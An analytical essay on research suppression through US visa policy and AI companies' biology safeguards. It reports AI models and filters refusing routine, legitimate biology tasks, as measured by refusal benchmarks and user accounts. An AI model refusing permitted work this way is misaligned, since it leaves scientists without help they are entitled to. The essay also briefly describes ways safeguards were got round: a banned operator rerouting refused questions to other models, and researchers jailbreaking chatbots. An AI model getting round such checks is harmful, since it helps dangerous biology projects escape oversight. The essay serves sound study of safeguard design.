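In March 2025 the State Department told its officers to check all student visa applicants' social media for links to terrorism, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. An officer who finds such links can refuse the visa. The department can also revoke the visa of someone already in the country, and the Department of Homeland Security can then detain and try to deport that person. Permanent residents don't depend on a visa, but the secretary of state can declare them deportable on foreign policy grounds. The law normally exempts lawful opinions from this power, but the secretary can override the exemption by personally deciding that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake, as the American Association of University Professors' *Principal and Response Brief* (2026) explains.

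Homeland Security also found campus protesters through Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it considers hostile to Israel, Jews or America. Its intelligence analysts started with more than 5,000 names from the site and wrote reports on about 200 people. More than 75% of the cases they referred for deportation began with a name from the site, according to JTA (2025), a Jewish news agency.

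The reports covered scholarship as well as protest. The one on Badar Khan Suri, a scholar at Georgetown University, included details of his course, links to his university web page and descriptions of his research, according to The Hoya, a student newspaper there. It also repeated other people's claims that he spread "Hamas propaganda".

Peter Hatch, who ran the intelligence office, testified that his staff independently verified their information. He called the reports purely factual and said they followed standard practice, The Harvard Crimson reported. But the trial judge found that the reports repeated accusations nobody had checked. Analysts could easily confirm that someone had written an article, but this did not establish whether it was antisemitic. John Armstrong, the senior State Department official who reviewed the cases, had no formal guidance on the term. He thought calling Israel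 an apartheid state could be grounds for deportation. A similar problem arose with the humanities grants, because the official who asked ChatGPT about DEI never defined the term.

Armstrong revoked the visa of Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an opinion piece criticising how the university handled student resolutions on Israel. The memo he approved acknowledged that Homeland Security had supplied no evidence of antisemitic activity or support for terrorism. She spent six weeks in detention, according to the Associated Press' *Judge warns Trump administration from changing plaintiffs immigration status* (2026).

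### Reports of AI screening

It is unclear whether AI picked out any of these people. Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) relied on unnamed senior officials, who said that AI would help review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders under an effort called "Catch and Revoke". According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, in an entry it still labels "reported", the officials also planned to search news reports, lawsuits by Jewish students and a government database of foreign students for visa holders arrested at protests.

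State Department guidance disclosed at the trial confirms that "Catch and Revoke" existed, but the professors' detailed account of the evidence describes analysts, lists and memos and does not mention AI. The digital rights group EFF also says the program's full scope is unclear. In April 2025 the data analysis company Palantir received a government award, which the tracking project lists as background to a lawsuit over alleged surveillance of foreigners. A contract or a vendor's advertisement can show what an agency bought, but not whether the software led to anyone's arrest.

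Screening on the scale Axios described could easily produce more false positives than real targets. If software read 50,000 students' accounts and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would flag about 500 harmless students. By comparison, the administration revoked about 300 visas in its first round, most of which Secretary of State Marco Rubio linked to protests. Human review would help only if reviewers rejected weak cases, but Andre Watson, the Homeland Security official who passed protesters' cases to the State Department, approved every case he received.

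### AAUP v. Rubio

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued in March 2025, and the case went to a nine-day trial in July. In September, federal judge William Young found that officials had set out to deport a few people publicly to frighten others out of supporting Palestinians. He ruled that this violated the First Amendment.

Nadje Al-Ali, a professor at Brown University and a permanent resident, gave the clearest evidence of lost research. In early 2025 she had begun an article about Hamas and Israel. She testified that fear of being targeted made her give up research projects on Palestine and funded research that required travel. She also stopped attending protests and signing open letters. The government had taken no action against her, but the judge believed her account. His findings on two other professors concern public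 writing, open letters and protests, so they are weaker evidence of lost research.

In *Laird*, the Supreme Court had rejected a suit by people who complained only that the Army was watching them. Al-Ali's complaint went beyond surveillance. Officials had already detained people for similar speech and President Trump had promised more arrests, so Young considered her fear reasonable.

In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also ruled that the court would presume retaliation if the government changed the immigration status of anyone who had belonged to either association during the case, unless the person's status had expired or the person had committed a crime since the September ruling. The associations had not asked for this protection and did not object when an appeals court suspended it in April. They want an injunction instead. The government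 denies ever having such a policy, so the associations expect officials to carry on as before.

On appeal, the government argues that the professors' fears are subjective and that the law keeps disputes over deportation out of ordinary federal courts. In January 2026, another appeals court accepted a similar argument against Mahmoud Khalil, a former Columbia University student whom the government wants to deport over his part in protests. The court ruled that he must first finish his case in the immigration courts. The AAUP replies that nobody can deport an association, so it has no case to finish. That seems right, because even Al-Ali could not go to an immigration court unless the government tried to deport her. By late November 2026, both sides had filed their arguments and were waiting for a hearing date, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University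 Professors v. Rubio*.

A federal judge in California also ruled in August 2026 that policies of deporting foreign students for their speech were unconstitutional, in a suit by Stanford University's student newspaper. Foreign students there had refused to cover the war in Gaza, asked editors to take down their articles or left the paper, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*. The judge also found the rules so vague that foreigners had to guess what might get them deported.

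### The policy on foreign censorship

In May 2025 Rubio announced that the United States would refuse visas to foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans". Law&Crime's *Marco Rubio is the one who's actually engaging in 'brazen' censorship* reports his complaint that foreign officials had threatened to arrest people in the United States over social media posts and had demanded that American platforms apply foreign rules worldwide. His concern is reasonable because a foreign regulator can limit what Americans read by fining a platform, and Americans cannot vote that regulator out. In July the State Department revoked the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice and several of his colleagues.

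In December the department extended the policy to people who study or moderate online content. It sent its officers a cable about H-1B visas, which are for skilled workers, including some professors. The government acknowledges the cable but has never released it. According to press reports, officers had to search applicants' résumés, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for work on misinformation, fact-checking, online safety or content moderation (deciding which posts a platform removes, labels or hides). The reports say officers were to try to refuse the visa if they found such work.

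Later that month Rubio barred five people from the United States. One was a former European commissioner who had warned Elon Musk that his platform X could face penalties under European law. The other four led organisations that track false information or help victims of online abuse. One of them, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, was already a permanent resident, and Rubio declared him deportable. A court temporarily blocked his detention.

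### The Coalition's lawsuit

Ahmed's organisation belongs to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries and sued in March 2026. Its complaint describes an adjunct professor who studied online harms to children and left the country for fear of deportation. A permanent resident who specialised in content moderation moved to more "politically neutral" topics. Another professor stopped writing opinion pieces and decided not to hold public events for a new book on disinformation, according to KIOS's *Trump is using immigration policy to suppress speech, lawsuit claims* (2026). All three spoke anonymously.

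*Protecting Science from Government Intimidation* (Matias, 2026) cites a declaration by an early-career computer scientist who works on online safety, under the pseudonym Blake. Blake was about to look for a job in a field where employers consider talks given abroad, but stayed in the country and wrote, "[I] shifted the focus of my research".

Matias, a Cornell professor who supports the lawsuit, adds that such caution can damage a career later. A hiring committee unaware of the policy may prefer a candidate who gave more talks. Fear could push people out of a field even if no official flagged them and every committee followed fair rules. Matias suspects this may have happened to Blake but has no proof.

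The Coalition also suspended its events in the United States and split its annual summit in two so that nobody had to cross the US border, which cost tens of thousands of dollars. Some foreign members refused to put their names to its report on the state of the field. EFF told the court that outside researchers help social media users by finding platforms that apply their rules inconsistently, and that the platforms have often changed the rules in response (Bhatti and Muchhal, 2026, *Amicus Briefs Say Trump Immigration Policy Chills Researchers’ Speech*).

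The government replied that the policy covers only people who help foreign governments censor Americans. At a hearing in May 2026, its lawyer said the people it had acted against had worked for or with foreign governments, according to *Dispatch from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (Radsch, 2026). But when Judge James Boasberg pressed him, the lawyer could not tie the four organisation leaders to any use of a foreign government's power.

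Judge Boasberg suspended the policy on July 14 in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who force American platforms to remove lawful speech. But the policy threatened foreigners who wanted more content moderation and left alone those who wanted less, so he concluded that it probably violated the First Amendment by punishing one side of a debate.

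The judge's order suspends the policy for everyone it covers, including people outside the Coalition, but only while the case continues. He did not rule on any individual visa or deportation. He also declined to forbid officials from using case information against the Coalition's members, because suspending the policy had already reduced that risk. He clarified the order in October and November at the Coalition's request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. The policy was still suspended in early December 2026.

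### How many researchers changed course

The sworn accounts are good evidence that some researchers dropped topics or stopped travelling. They cannot show how common this was, because lawyers chose the witnesses and the AAUP alone has about 50,000 members. The closest thing to a count comes from the Middle East Studies Association, which has just over 2,000 members and expected to end the year with about 10% fewer than it had forecast, or roughly 200 people. Some of them may have had other reasons for not joining or renewing, and people can leave an association without giving up their research.

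In a nationally representative survey of American academic scientists by SciOPS, 70% said they had become less able to recruit foreign students or postdoctoral researchers. Just over half had heard foreign students or postdoctoral researchers worry about deportation, according to Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*. The survey's organisers suggest that visa policy contributed to the recruitment problem, but they did not test this. Matias cites the survey's finding that 36% of scientists had abandoned plans for at least one project because they feared negative consequences. That figure includes American citizens, many of whom may have feared for their grants, as the economists who changed their abstracts probably did.

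Times Higher Education reported another survey, in which 43% of political scientists felt less free to discuss Israel and Palestine than before Trump took office, and 42% felt less free to discuss DEI. The government had used deportation mainly against speech about Israel and Palestine, and grant cuts against work on DEI. The similar figures suggest that much of the caution had a more general cause than visas. But the published figures do not separate foreigners from citizens, and foreigners might have answered very differently.

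Conference programmes could provide a better test. An investigator could use them to compare foreign researchers in the United States who study misinformation with those in other parts of computer science, including only people who regularly spoke abroad before December 2025. Both groups would share the general fear of visa trouble, so a larger drop in talks abroad among the misinformation researchers would suggest that the censorship policy caused the difference. The programmes would also show whether these researchers returned to conferences abroad after July 2026, as some Coalition members said they would if the policy ended.

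Such a study would need several years of earlier data because the field was already in trouble. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a leading centre for research on disinformation, lost its funding and leadership after a congressional investigation and private lawsuits, and had largely collapsed by June 2024. American researchers would also be a poor comparison group. Radsch, a Coalition member, says some US citizens have told her they too avoid the subject for fear of retaliation.

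## AI companies' monitoring of biologists

AI companies can see research much earlier than US visa officers could, because biologists use chatbots to plan experiments, analyse data and draft grant applications. The officers had to search résumés and LinkedIn profiles to find out whether an applicant had worked on misinformation. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, blocked its most capable public model from answering almost all biology questions for two months. It also banned the accounts of several working scientists without claiming that they meant any harm. Tests show that some leading models refuse a large share of legitimate research tasks, but nobody has shown that a biologist gave up a project as a result.

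### From classifier to investigator

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that check both what users ask and what the model writes. If a classifier detects a request in a restricted area, an older and less capable Claude model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said that it had made these safeguards cautious so that it could release the model sooner, and that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor measure of how often they affected biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later explained that the model had launched with almost all biology queries blocked.

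Anthropic trains the biology classifier on examples that fit written rules about what to allow. As a safety margin, the classifier also diverts requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in the company's own tests. Patients, students and doctors benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5, and Anthropic wrote that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

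An answer from Opus 5 is much better than none, so this is a mild form of blocking. But the Opus models have their own classifiers, which can block a request outright.

A blocked request can also lead to a human investigation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May in which the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and escape immunity. Staff reviewed the request, noticed that a military research institute would host the work, and investigated further. They traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. They banned every account they could connect to the platform and shared their findings with other AI companies and government authorities.

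Investigators can read only what the company has kept. Anthropic decided to keep business customers' traffic for 30 days when they use Fable 5 or models of similar ability. It promised to delete the data after that in almost all cases, log every time an employee looked at it, and use it only for safety. After customers complained, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that large customers would be able to store the data on their own cloud servers, where their own staff would normally do any human review. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use the model with no retention. The offer is for enterprises, so a biologist who pays for her own subscription cannot use it.

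Anthropic has started doing biology itself, which gives other scientists another reason to care who reads their drafts. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report, says that the company has built a laboratory near San Francisco and intends to run drug programs. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic's promise to use retained data only for safety should protect scientists whose work competes with its own, but they have no easy way to check that the company keeps that promise.

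OpenAI similarly trains its models to decline some requests, runs extra checks on sensitive biology questions and bans accounts, according to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users asked it about poisons and biological weapons. Experts who later read some of the conversations found parts of the answers dangerously accurate.

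### Anthropic's five cases

The chikungunya project is one of five biology cases in Anthropic's September report.

| Research | What the classifier did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Blocked the requests | Bans, but the platform's operator was back within days |
| Bird flu in mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Ban |
| Poxviruses and the immune system | Let the work through | Ban |
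| Animal venoms, mainly for painkillers | Let most of the work through | Ban for hiding the user's location |
| Redesigned toxins | Let most of the work through | Ban for hiding the user's location |

Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and countries because identifying them could put them in danger. It argues that nobody can reliably work out a user's intentions from technical questions. Teams that want to weaken a poxvirus for a vaccine and teams that want to strengthen it both need to know which genes help the virus evade the immune system. The scientists may not know the purpose of their work either. The Soviet weapons program Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

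This is a strong argument for caution. Bird flu has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, though it does not yet spread easily between people. A laboratory accident with a strain that did spread easily could be catastrophic, even if researchers had good reasons for making it.

The evidence of concealment is weaker. Anthropic bars only a few regions, including China, Iran and Russia, according to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams. The company treats a hidden location as a sign that a researcher knew she had to work covertly. But any scientist in a barred country has to hide her location to use Claude, even to plan a malaria trial. In the last case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxin and of viral proteins vague in progress reports. She may have been hiding weapons work, or protecting unpublished results from competitors.

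Anthropic's search suggests that innocent explanations are common. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. Reuters noted that Anthropic's account of the five cases had drawn some scepticism.

In the chikungunya case, the research continued after the accounts were banned. The operator returned under new identities and changed the platform to send questions Claude was likely to refuse to other companies' models. Claude later helped edit the scientists' results. In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weak models over several weeks, and Anthropic estimates that the models provided mainly clerical help. If that estimate is right, the block did some good, because a stronger model would have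 contributed more to a dangerous project.

Anthropic also sees this monitoring as a source of intelligence. It notes in its report that scientists tell chatbots about plans that governments cannot otherwise see, and it lists policy action and, in extreme cases, law enforcement as possible responses. American cryptographers in the 1980s could decide whether to send the NSA a manuscript, but a biologist who writes her grant application with a chatbot has already shown it to the company. Some scientists who learn this may stop using chatbots for unpublished work, though no one seems to have measured such a chilling effect.

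American researchers who lose an account also have fewer legal options than those who lost humanities grants. The First Amendment restricts the government, while a private company can generally choose its customers. A researcher might have a better case if she could show that officials told the company to exclude her.

### Two tests with different answers

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents refuse biological research. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, opening files and running programs. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks. They based 61 routine tasks on published research; one, for example, involves designing small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The other 46 were fictional requests with a concealed hazard. In one of them, the user asks for help producing a protein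 that can be identified as a toxin only by examining the attached file.

The team ran every task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that turns it into an agent. These systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine work more often, and Anthropic's Opus models had the highest rates for both. Suppose a system with the highest rate on each set received equal numbers of routine and hazardous tasks. The hazardous share of the tasks it refused would be

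62 ÷ (62 + 74) ≈ 46%.

Refusing tasks at random would have given 50%. The share would be far smaller with real users, because malicious users are as rare among them as in the base-rate example at the start.

Most refusals came from filters that the companies run before the model starts reasoning. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model declined 4%. Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), which suggests the filters were reacting to technical vocabulary found in both sets. Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether tasks were safe instead of carrying them out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then caught 14.5–19.6% of the hazards, compared with 13% before. This small gain is uncertain because the filters blocked many requests before the models could judge them.

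False alarms do more damage in long tasks, since a single block can ruin the whole job. Suppose a filter has a 2% chance of wrongly stopping each step, and its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that it will interrupt a task of 30 steps is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

The specialists made the test deliberately hard for filters by hiding the hazards in data files and avoiding suspicious words, so the results are weak evidence of how a filter would treat someone who openly asked for help with a weapon. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that some of the routine tasks were not perfectly safe. Many of the researchers work for LatchBio or American Wetware, two companies that want to use AI agents for biology and would benefit from fewer refusals. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who led the study with a colleague from LatchBio,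 described his daily experience with the leading models as "one of frustration".

A second test found far fewer refusals of harmless questions. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports results for 52 models on 542 questions written by specialists. SecureBio thinks models should answer the 144 harmless questions for everyone, the 149 on dual-use research only for verified researchers, and the 249 most dangerous for no one. Almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and the lowest score was 75%. Refusal rates on the other 398 questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%.

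BioSecBench-Refusal and BioTIER count refusals of dual-use research differently. If a model refuses to help a virologist with the kind of work that journals already publish, BioSecBench-Refusal can count this as a hindrance to research, while BioTIER can count it as a success because the model has no information about who is asking. SecureBio calls the refusal of legitimate science a minority problem. That is probably right for students and patients, but SecureBio's figures cannot show the same for professional pathogen researchers. BioTIER also uses single questions, which give a filter fewer chances to interrupt than a long task does.

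Both tests suggest that models are poor at ranking danger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives November BioTIER results for a newer model, Beam, which answered 97.2% of the harmless questions. It refused 67.3% of the questions on dual-use research but only 62.9% of those on catastrophic harm. The difference could be due to chance, but a well-tuned model should have refused many more of the catastrophic ones.

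Better filters seem possible, although *BioTIER* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, cites earlier work on 32 models in which those that blocked more harmful requests also tended to reject more harmless ones. But when Google added a filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro, SecureBio found that refusals of the dangerous questions rose by almost 30%, while the model answered the harmless ones as before. During the same three months, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive. Such changes make it hard for a scientist to plan, since a model that helped with the first half of a project may refuse to help with the second.

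### Delayed work and other models

Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with researchers' work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents. Digital Trends and Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, both rely on a single source for this, the Wall Street Journal. The account doesn't show that the outbreak lasted longer or that anyone abandoned the work. But few people have a better reason to ask about a pathogen than CDC staff in an outbreak, and the restrictions reportedly hindered even them. For this reason, the Journal reported, OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions.

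Other scientists have used a different model. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe a small comparison in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). Quick, a molecular biologist, asked how saponin, a soap-like substance from plants, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample. Laboratories use it to remove human DNA so that they can identify the microbes that remain. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick graded their reports.

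Opus 5 scored 75%, while the open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%, depending on the model and how long it was set to reason. DeepSeek's best report cost five cents and took three and a half minutes. The test used one question and one judge, who may have known which model wrote each report, so the ranking means little. But it does show that Quick could spend a few cents elsewhere and get what he had been refused.

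Researchers have made similar complaints about OpenAI in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on the company's user forum. A virologist in Taiwan could not get an answer about whether acidity changes inside infected cells, and says the restrictions are forcing them to switch to other AI services. An immunology student in the United States says the filters limit half of their work. A diabetes researcher planned to go back to Claude. Annoyed users are more likely to post, so the thread cannot show how common the problem is.

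No published study yet shows that biologists have abandoned research because an AI model refused to help or because a company was watching. The benchmarks count models' refusals but do not follow scientists afterwards. The individual accounts describe delays, frustration and switching to another model, and in Anthropic's best-documented case the research continued. Some projects may have ended without anyone recording the reason, particularly where a scientist had no time to try a second model. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models with matched questions that differed only in the biological target. It calls it an open question whether cautious filters prevent real harm or mainly impede legitimate research.

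### Trusted access

The companies' main answer to these complaints is trusted access, a scheme in which an AI company lifts some restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic developed its version for biologists with the US government. The program gives approved professionals Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. In September only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more American and foreign partners.

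The company has also offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that biologists and chemists will be limited to the Opus models for now. Scientists can also apply for free credits worth up to $50,000 a project. Anthropic puts these proposals through a biosecurity assessment, so it reviews some research as a funder before the scientists put any questions to the model. Anthropic says that projects in its rare disease program may qualify for an exemption if they are likely to trigger the classifiers.

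OpenAI has a model for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind. Academic laboratories at US universities and organisations with business contracts can apply for it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. A separate scheme loosens the restrictions on the company's ordinary models, but only for organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The organisation needs a system for reporting misconduct, controls against abuse by its own staff and a named person who oversees access. It must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. It must also cover third-party claims that result from a breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this.

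A drug company with lawyers and security staff can easily accept such terms, but a professor with two students would have to persuade her university to sign, and its lawyers might not consider one laboratory's access to a chatbot worth the liability. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

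Trusted access programs could also provide the missing evidence about lost research. If a program has more qualified applicants than places, the company could choose among them by lottery, then compare what the accepted and rejected applicants publish over the next few years. The random selection would make the comparison fair. It would still leave out scientists who could not apply, who may lose the most.

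### Know Your Scientist

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose a more systematic version for AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules. They borrow the idea from banks, which must check who their customers are and watch for suspicious payments. They argue that companies should look more closely at who is asking, because software cannot reliably predict whether a new protein will be dangerous.

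The system has three tiers. In the first, a researcher applies through her university, hospital or company, which confirms her identity and purpose and checks that she is not on a government exclusion list. The AI company decides which institutions to trust and sets stricter conditions for riskier tools. In the second tier, software compares the designs she produces with known pathogens and other hazards. The third tier monitors her activity over weeks or months for patterns that don't fit her declared research. Software can freeze a suspicious design for review, but only a person can suspend the researcher.

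If a researcher produces designs that resemble influenza proteins, a reviewer will soon clear her if she has said that she is developing a flu vaccine, but will look more closely if she has said that she studies mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Using context this way should produce fewer false positives than a filter that reacts to the word "virus". A scientist would also have to explain herself only once, instead of running into a refusal every few questions.

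The same rule could discourage people from changing direction. The studies of Google's departure from China suggest that inventors benefit from ideas far outside their own field. A mitochondria researcher might follow such an idea into virology, and the third tier would treat that as an anomaly. He could update his declaration, but people often explore an idea before they know whether it deserves a project. Some probably wouldn't explore it if doing so might lead to a review.

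Feldman and colleagues also want companies to share lists of users and institutions that have lost access for misuse. Otherwise a dangerous user could move to a competitor. But honest scientists now get around mistaken refusals the same way, and with a shared list, one company's error could shut a researcher out of every major tool. This measure seems the most likely in the proposal to make researchers abandon projects that would otherwise only be delayed, so it would need a quick and independent appeal process.

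### Researchers without an institution behind them

Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an independent researcher if it checked the project and took responsibility for it. They see little reason to give people outside institutions unsupervised access to tools that could design a pandemic virus, because most designs are useless without a laboratory to test them. This argument is convincing for the most dangerous tools, but less so when applied to someone who analyses published genomes on a laptop, as many computational biologists do.

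A university would also have little reason to sponsor an outsider. It could lose its own access if the outsider misused the tool, and it might gain nothing if the project succeeded. A cautious administrator would therefore often refuse even a harmless applicant. Feldman and colleagues would count that refusal as a further sign of risk, which seems unfair, since the university may only have wanted to avoid the paperwork.

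Belonging to an institution does not always help. The virologist in Taiwan works at a university, but it has no contract with OpenAI and no budget for one, so researchers there pay for their own accounts. The immunology student's department pays for the subscription, yet OpenAI treats it as a personal account. The student suggested a yearly check of individuals' identity, publications and grant records. That would cost the company more than trusting a university's word, but it would admit many people whom the present schemes exclude.

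Foreign researchers have the fewest options. GPT-Rosalind's academic plan is for American universities, and Anthropic's biology program began with American organisations. Another user in the forum thread pointed out that scientists in Brazil already have less equipment, software and money than those at major research centres, and that AI tools could have narrowed the gap. One of the exclusion lists in the *Know Your Scientist* proposal, the US Commerce Department's Entity List, includes several Chinese universities. Everyone at those universities could lose access, even if their work had nothing to do with weapons.

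### The case for blocking

Losses like these could be worth accepting if screening prevented even one attack. David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford, tested a chatbot that explained how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and suggested a place to release it. It also gave steps he had not asked about, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). He thought the safeguards the company then added were insufficient. Anthropic says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give an attacker abilities not available anywhere else. Anthropic also cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active chemical and biological weapons programs.

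A small reduction in risk can justify a lot of inconvenience. Suppose that an engineered pandemic would kill 10 million people, and that screening lowers the chance of one by 1 in 100,000 each year. Screening would then save an average of

10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 lives a year.

But if the block also delayed a treatment that saves 1,200 lives a year by one month, 100 more people would die. Nobody knows how many deaths blocking actually prevents or how many it causes through delay, and estimates of the deaths prevented depend heavily on what an attacker could do without the model.

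SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading closed ones, and even the most cautious open model refused fewer than half of SecureBio's dangerous questions. It concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are freely available. Researchers at Cisco also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in short conversations. Determined attackers therefore have other ways to get help, and the filters most easily stop busy scientists who don't try to evade them.

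Blocking still has some use. Many would-be attackers are neither patient nor skilled, and a delay of four months gives governments some time to prepare for each new ability. The argument for blocking is strongest for the small set of questions about catastrophic weapons that SecureBio wants models to refuse to answer for anyone, since few scientists need to ask them. It is much weaker for whole fields such as virology and toxicology, where most people who ask have a good reason and many can get an answer from another model the same day.

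## Proposals to monitor research for dangerous discoveries

When AI companies screen biologists' questions, the dangerous knowledge usually exists already. Other proposals would intervene earlier, in the experiments, data and papers that produce it. They would suppress some research on purpose, so the loss of research is not enough reason to reject them. They would also require identifying the few dangerous projects and leaving the rest alone, which is hard even for experts.

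### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories made bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus, H5N1, was very deadly but rarely passed between people, and some virologists thought it would never spread easily among them. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam put a few mutations into H5N1 and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could infect animals in neighbouring cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu. The NIH had paid for both projects. Both teams wanted to publish the mutations so that health officials could look for them in viruses from poultry.

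The US government sent the manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts set up after the anthrax letters of 2001. In December 2011 the board made its first request of this kind, asking the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members thought a pandemic caused by such a virus could be catastrophic, and that only a limited number of scientists and officials needed the details. Fouchier had added to the alarm by telling a reporter that his virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make.

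On March 30, 2012, the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised papers made clear that no ferret had died after catching either virus through the air. Members also heard more evidence that knowing the mutations would help officials assess wild viruses, some of which already had part of the set. Finally, the government had no workable and lawful way to send the details only to people who needed them, as originally planned. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February had run into the same problem and favoured full publication.

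The argument about the ferrets was weaker than it sounded, since someone with the methods could try them on another strain. The argument about access was stronger, because a restriction that also kept the details from flu laboratories in Indonesia or Egypt, where people were catching the virus, would have worked against its own purpose. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

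The board could only advise, so its request was not a prior restraint. The Dutch government went further by requiring Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. From October 2014 to December 2017 the US government withheld money from new experiments that might make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous.

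No one is known to have used the two papers to make a weapon, but this is weak evidence about the original risk because few people had the skill to try. The timing of the review was a clearer failure, because the board saw the papers only after the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his results at a conference.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose classifying data before anyone collects them and building the restricted access that was missing in 2012. They are mainly concerned with AI models trained on genetic sequences. These models learn patterns in DNA or proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text, and can then generate new sequences.

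The paper's best evidence concerns Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across the living world. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. As they intended, the model did poorly on tests involving human viruses. Some of the paper's authors then gave it extra training on those viruses. It got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Others can therefore easily undo a developer's decision to leave data out if the model is open-weight and the data are public.

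The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), each with its own controls.

| Level | Data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, download limits, logs, software that looks for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive outside a host or evade tests | The above, plus identity checks, hardware keys and hidden marks in the data |
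| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use, a secure computing environment, tracking of how users type and move the cursor |
| BDL-4 | Variants of possible pandemic viruses that are more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than natural ones | Screening in advance, facial recognition, a secure computing environment |

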